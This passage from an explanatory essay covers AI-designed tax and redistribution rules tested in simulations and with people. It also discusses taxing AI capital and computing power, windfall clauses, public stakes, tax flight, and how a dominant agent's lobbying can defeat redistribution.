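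The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy where everyone made one decision, the planner learned the same rates as the formula. In the building economy, the product of equality and productivity was higher under the planner than under the formula, by 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten.

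High-earning agents learned to bunch their income into certain years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. When the planner raised the rate on a bracket that only the most skilled builder reached, the two least skilled agents earned less because the builder bought less wood and stone from them. Taxing a dominant agent can therefore reduce its suppliers' income and offset part of what they gain from redistribution.

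The improvement was smaller with real people. In a first version of *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng and colleagues' learned tax gave human participants about the same balance of equality and productivity as the Saez formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on how the designer defines welfare, and on taxpayers having no options outside the simulation. A dominant agent could emigrate or lobby, for example, which the simulated agents couldn't do. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for real-world policy.

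### Rules tested on people

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for. In each round of their game, four players chose how much to invest in a shared fund, which grew by 60% before the rule divided it. One player received 10 coins a round and the others received between 2 and 10.

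Sharing the fund fairly without discouraging the richest player from investing is difficult. Suppose one player has 10 coins, three others have 2 each, and everyone invests half. The 8 coins in the fund become 12.8. A rule that rewards players for the fraction they invest pays each of them 3.2 coins. The rich player ends the round with 8.2 coins but would have kept 10 by investing nothing.

The AI system's rule also rewarded players for the fraction of their income they invested, but paid almost nothing to those who invested less than about half. It won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against payment in proportion to the amount invested, and 54.5% against payment in proportion to the fraction invested. When starting incomes were most unequal, it had no reliable lead over payment for the fraction invested.

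Koster and colleagues trained another system on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. It mostly paid the three poorer players, and the rich one soon stopped investing, which left even the poorer players worse off. About 57% of participants preferred the first system's rule. In the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), 63% also preferred that rule to the decisions of trained human referees.

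The next experiment was closer to the problem of a dominant agent, because some of its rules produced one. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave four players a pool of 200 units. In each round a planner handed out resources, the players decided how much to return, and whatever they returned grew by 40%. The table shows how many groups still had active players after 40 rounds.

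| Rule for handing out the pool | At least one player active | All four active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| In proportion to what each player last returned | 60% | 0% |
| AI planner | 65% | 55% |

With equal shares, players could keep everything and still receive more, so the pool usually ran out. Proportional shares kept more pools going, but a player who returned nothing even once never received anything again, and often only one player was left. The AI planner cut off players who returned nothing for about one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. Under the planner, players earned about two and a half times as much as under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4.

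Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner. In the study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), the rule shares a fraction (R/200)²² of the pool R equally and divides the rest in proportion to what players returned. It shares all of a full pool of 200 equally, but only 32% of a pool of 190 and 10% of a pool of 180. The rule did about as well as the AI planner in one experiment and slightly worse than a retrained planner in another. Players found it fairer and easier to understand.

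Later work has mostly used simulations. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language model acting as tax planner outperformed the Saez formula, and *LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models to play taxpayers while it searches for better American tax brackets. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies planners for networks in which agents exchange resources only locally. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, warns that such results are only as valid as the simulated economy behind them. None of the experiments with people had a player who could change the rules.

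### Taxing AI capital or computing power

Governments now raise much of their revenue by taxing wages and consumption. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood describe two stages in which AI could erode both sources. If AI replaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces, governments can rely more on consumption taxes. If AI systems later use most of that output, for instance to build more AI systems, governments may have to tax those systems directly.

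Korinek and Lockwood compare the second kind of tax to harvesting a growing stock, where the best rate depends on how patient people are. Suppose AI capital worth $100 billion would grow by 20% a year without tax. A 2% tax raises $2 billion in the first year and a 10% tax raises $10 billion, but the capital grows faster under the 2% tax. After about 20 years, the 2% tax raises more each year. After 30 years, it raises about $440 billion a year, compared with $200 billion under the 10% tax.

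However, accepting low payments now in the hope of larger ones later can conflict with limiting concentration. If the leader's holdings grow 10 percentage points faster than everyone else's, a 2% tax lets its share reach 80% of all resources. Citizens who accept low payments now are trusting that their government will still be able to collect from such an agent in 30 years.

Computing power is easier to tax than profit, because officials can count chips and meter electricity, whereas a company can move its profits around on paper. But a tax on computing power is a wasteful way to raise money. The profit-maximising company from earlier bought 400 units at $1 each and made $400. With a tax of $1 a unit, it would buy only 100. The government would collect $100, but the company's profit would fall by $200. A 25% tax on profit would also raise $100, and the company would still use 400 units.

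The waste may be worthwhile if the goal is to reduce how much computing power the company holds. But a flat tax also reduces its rivals' purchases, and in Pinter's model a charge on capacity could harm people if the wrong sector paid it. Taxing only the largest owners would target the leader but reward it for splitting its holdings among companies that look independent.

### Promises, public stakes and shares of computing power

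In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. In an illustrative schedule, a company would give 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, a company that makes $5 trillion in profit would owe nothing on the first $100 billion and about $809 billion in total.

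Companies might agree to share windfall profits because a windfall is unlikely, so the promise has a low expected cost. But a company that owed $809 billion a year would have a strong reason to fight the contract in court or lobby to have it cancelled, and could afford to do so. OpenAI has already changed a somewhat similar commitment. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%.

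A public ownership stake gives citizens a share of a company's wealth before the company becomes dominant. If a public fund owns a quarter of a company whose share of the economy grows from 10% to 90%, the public's share grows from 2.5% to 22.5% without any new tax. But the company still controls all 90% unless the public's shares carry real votes. When the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. A government that owns part of a dominant company also profits from that dominance, so it has less reason to help the company's competitors.

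In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that everyone might receive a share of an advanced AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. People with no use for it would probably sell it, perhaps back to the dominant agent, so for them the scheme would work much like a cash payment. Those who kept their share would still depend on the owner of the data centre, which could cut them off.

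### Moving abroad and investing less

A company may respond to a tax by moving its profits or its next data centre abroad. Suppose the amount left to tax is proportional to (1 − t)^e, where t is now the tax rate on profit and e measures how strongly the company responds. Revenue is highest when t = 1/(1 + e), which is 80% if e is 0.25, 50% if e is 1, and 25% if e is 3. Existing data centres are hard to move, which keeps e low for a while, but if a government raises the tax for that reason, the company may build its next data centre elsewhere.

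Countries can avoid undercutting one another by agreeing on a minimum tax. More than 130 countries backed a 15% minimum for large multinationals in 2021. In January 2026, however, they agreed to exempt multinationals based in the United States, where most of the largest owners of AI computing power are based, from its main top-up rules. Countries have also found wealth taxes hard to keep. Twelve members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, taxed personal net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017.

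Redistribution can slow growth even if nobody moves or invests less, because it shifts resources from a fast-growing agent to slower ones. Suppose the leader's resources grow by 13% a year and everyone else's by 3%. With no tax, the others stay at 3%. With a 5% tax, the leader eventually holds half of the total and the others' holdings grow by 8% a year. A 10% tax eventually leaves the leader with almost none of the total, and growth falls back to 3%. If people mainly want to become richer, the 5% tax is much better for them, although it leaves one agent with half of everything.

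This assumes that the leader grows faster because it produces more. If it grows by outbidding others for a fixed supply of land or electricity, taxing it does not have this drawback.

### When the leader influences the tax

Boghosian and colleagues note that real oligarchs worry little about individual trades but lobby hard against taxes on wealth and inheritance. This makes sense in their model, because the oligarch reliably gains from trading with everyone else and only the tax limits its share of the wealth.

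The share equation can include such influence. Suppose lobbying reduces the official tax rate T to T(1 − s), so a leader with 40% of resources pays only 60% of the official rate. With many agents, the equation becomes

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(d − T).

The leader now ends up with everything if the official tax rate, T, is below the growth gap, and with almost nothing if T is above it. With a gap of 10 points, an official rate of 5% no longer holds the leader at half, because the effective rate falls as the leader grows.

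When the leader has stronger influence over the tax, the tax's success depends on when it starts. If a leader with a share s of resources pays a rate of T(1 − s)², where the official rate T is 20%, the tipping point is 50% of resources. A leader that starts with 40% shrinks to almost nothing, while one that starts with 60% eventually takes everything. Nobody knows how real influence grows with resources, so the exact tipping point means little, but a law that would have worked early could fail later at the same official rate.

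Governments can make a tax or a public fund harder to change by writing it into a constitution. Alaska did this in 1976 with its oil fund, so politicians cannot spend the principal. They still control the yearly payment to residents, and in most years since 2016 they have paid less than the formula in state law provides. Constitutional protection also works only if the dominant agent must obey the courts. If that agent is a state, no outside body can tax it, and other countries can only ask it to sign a treaty and keep to it.
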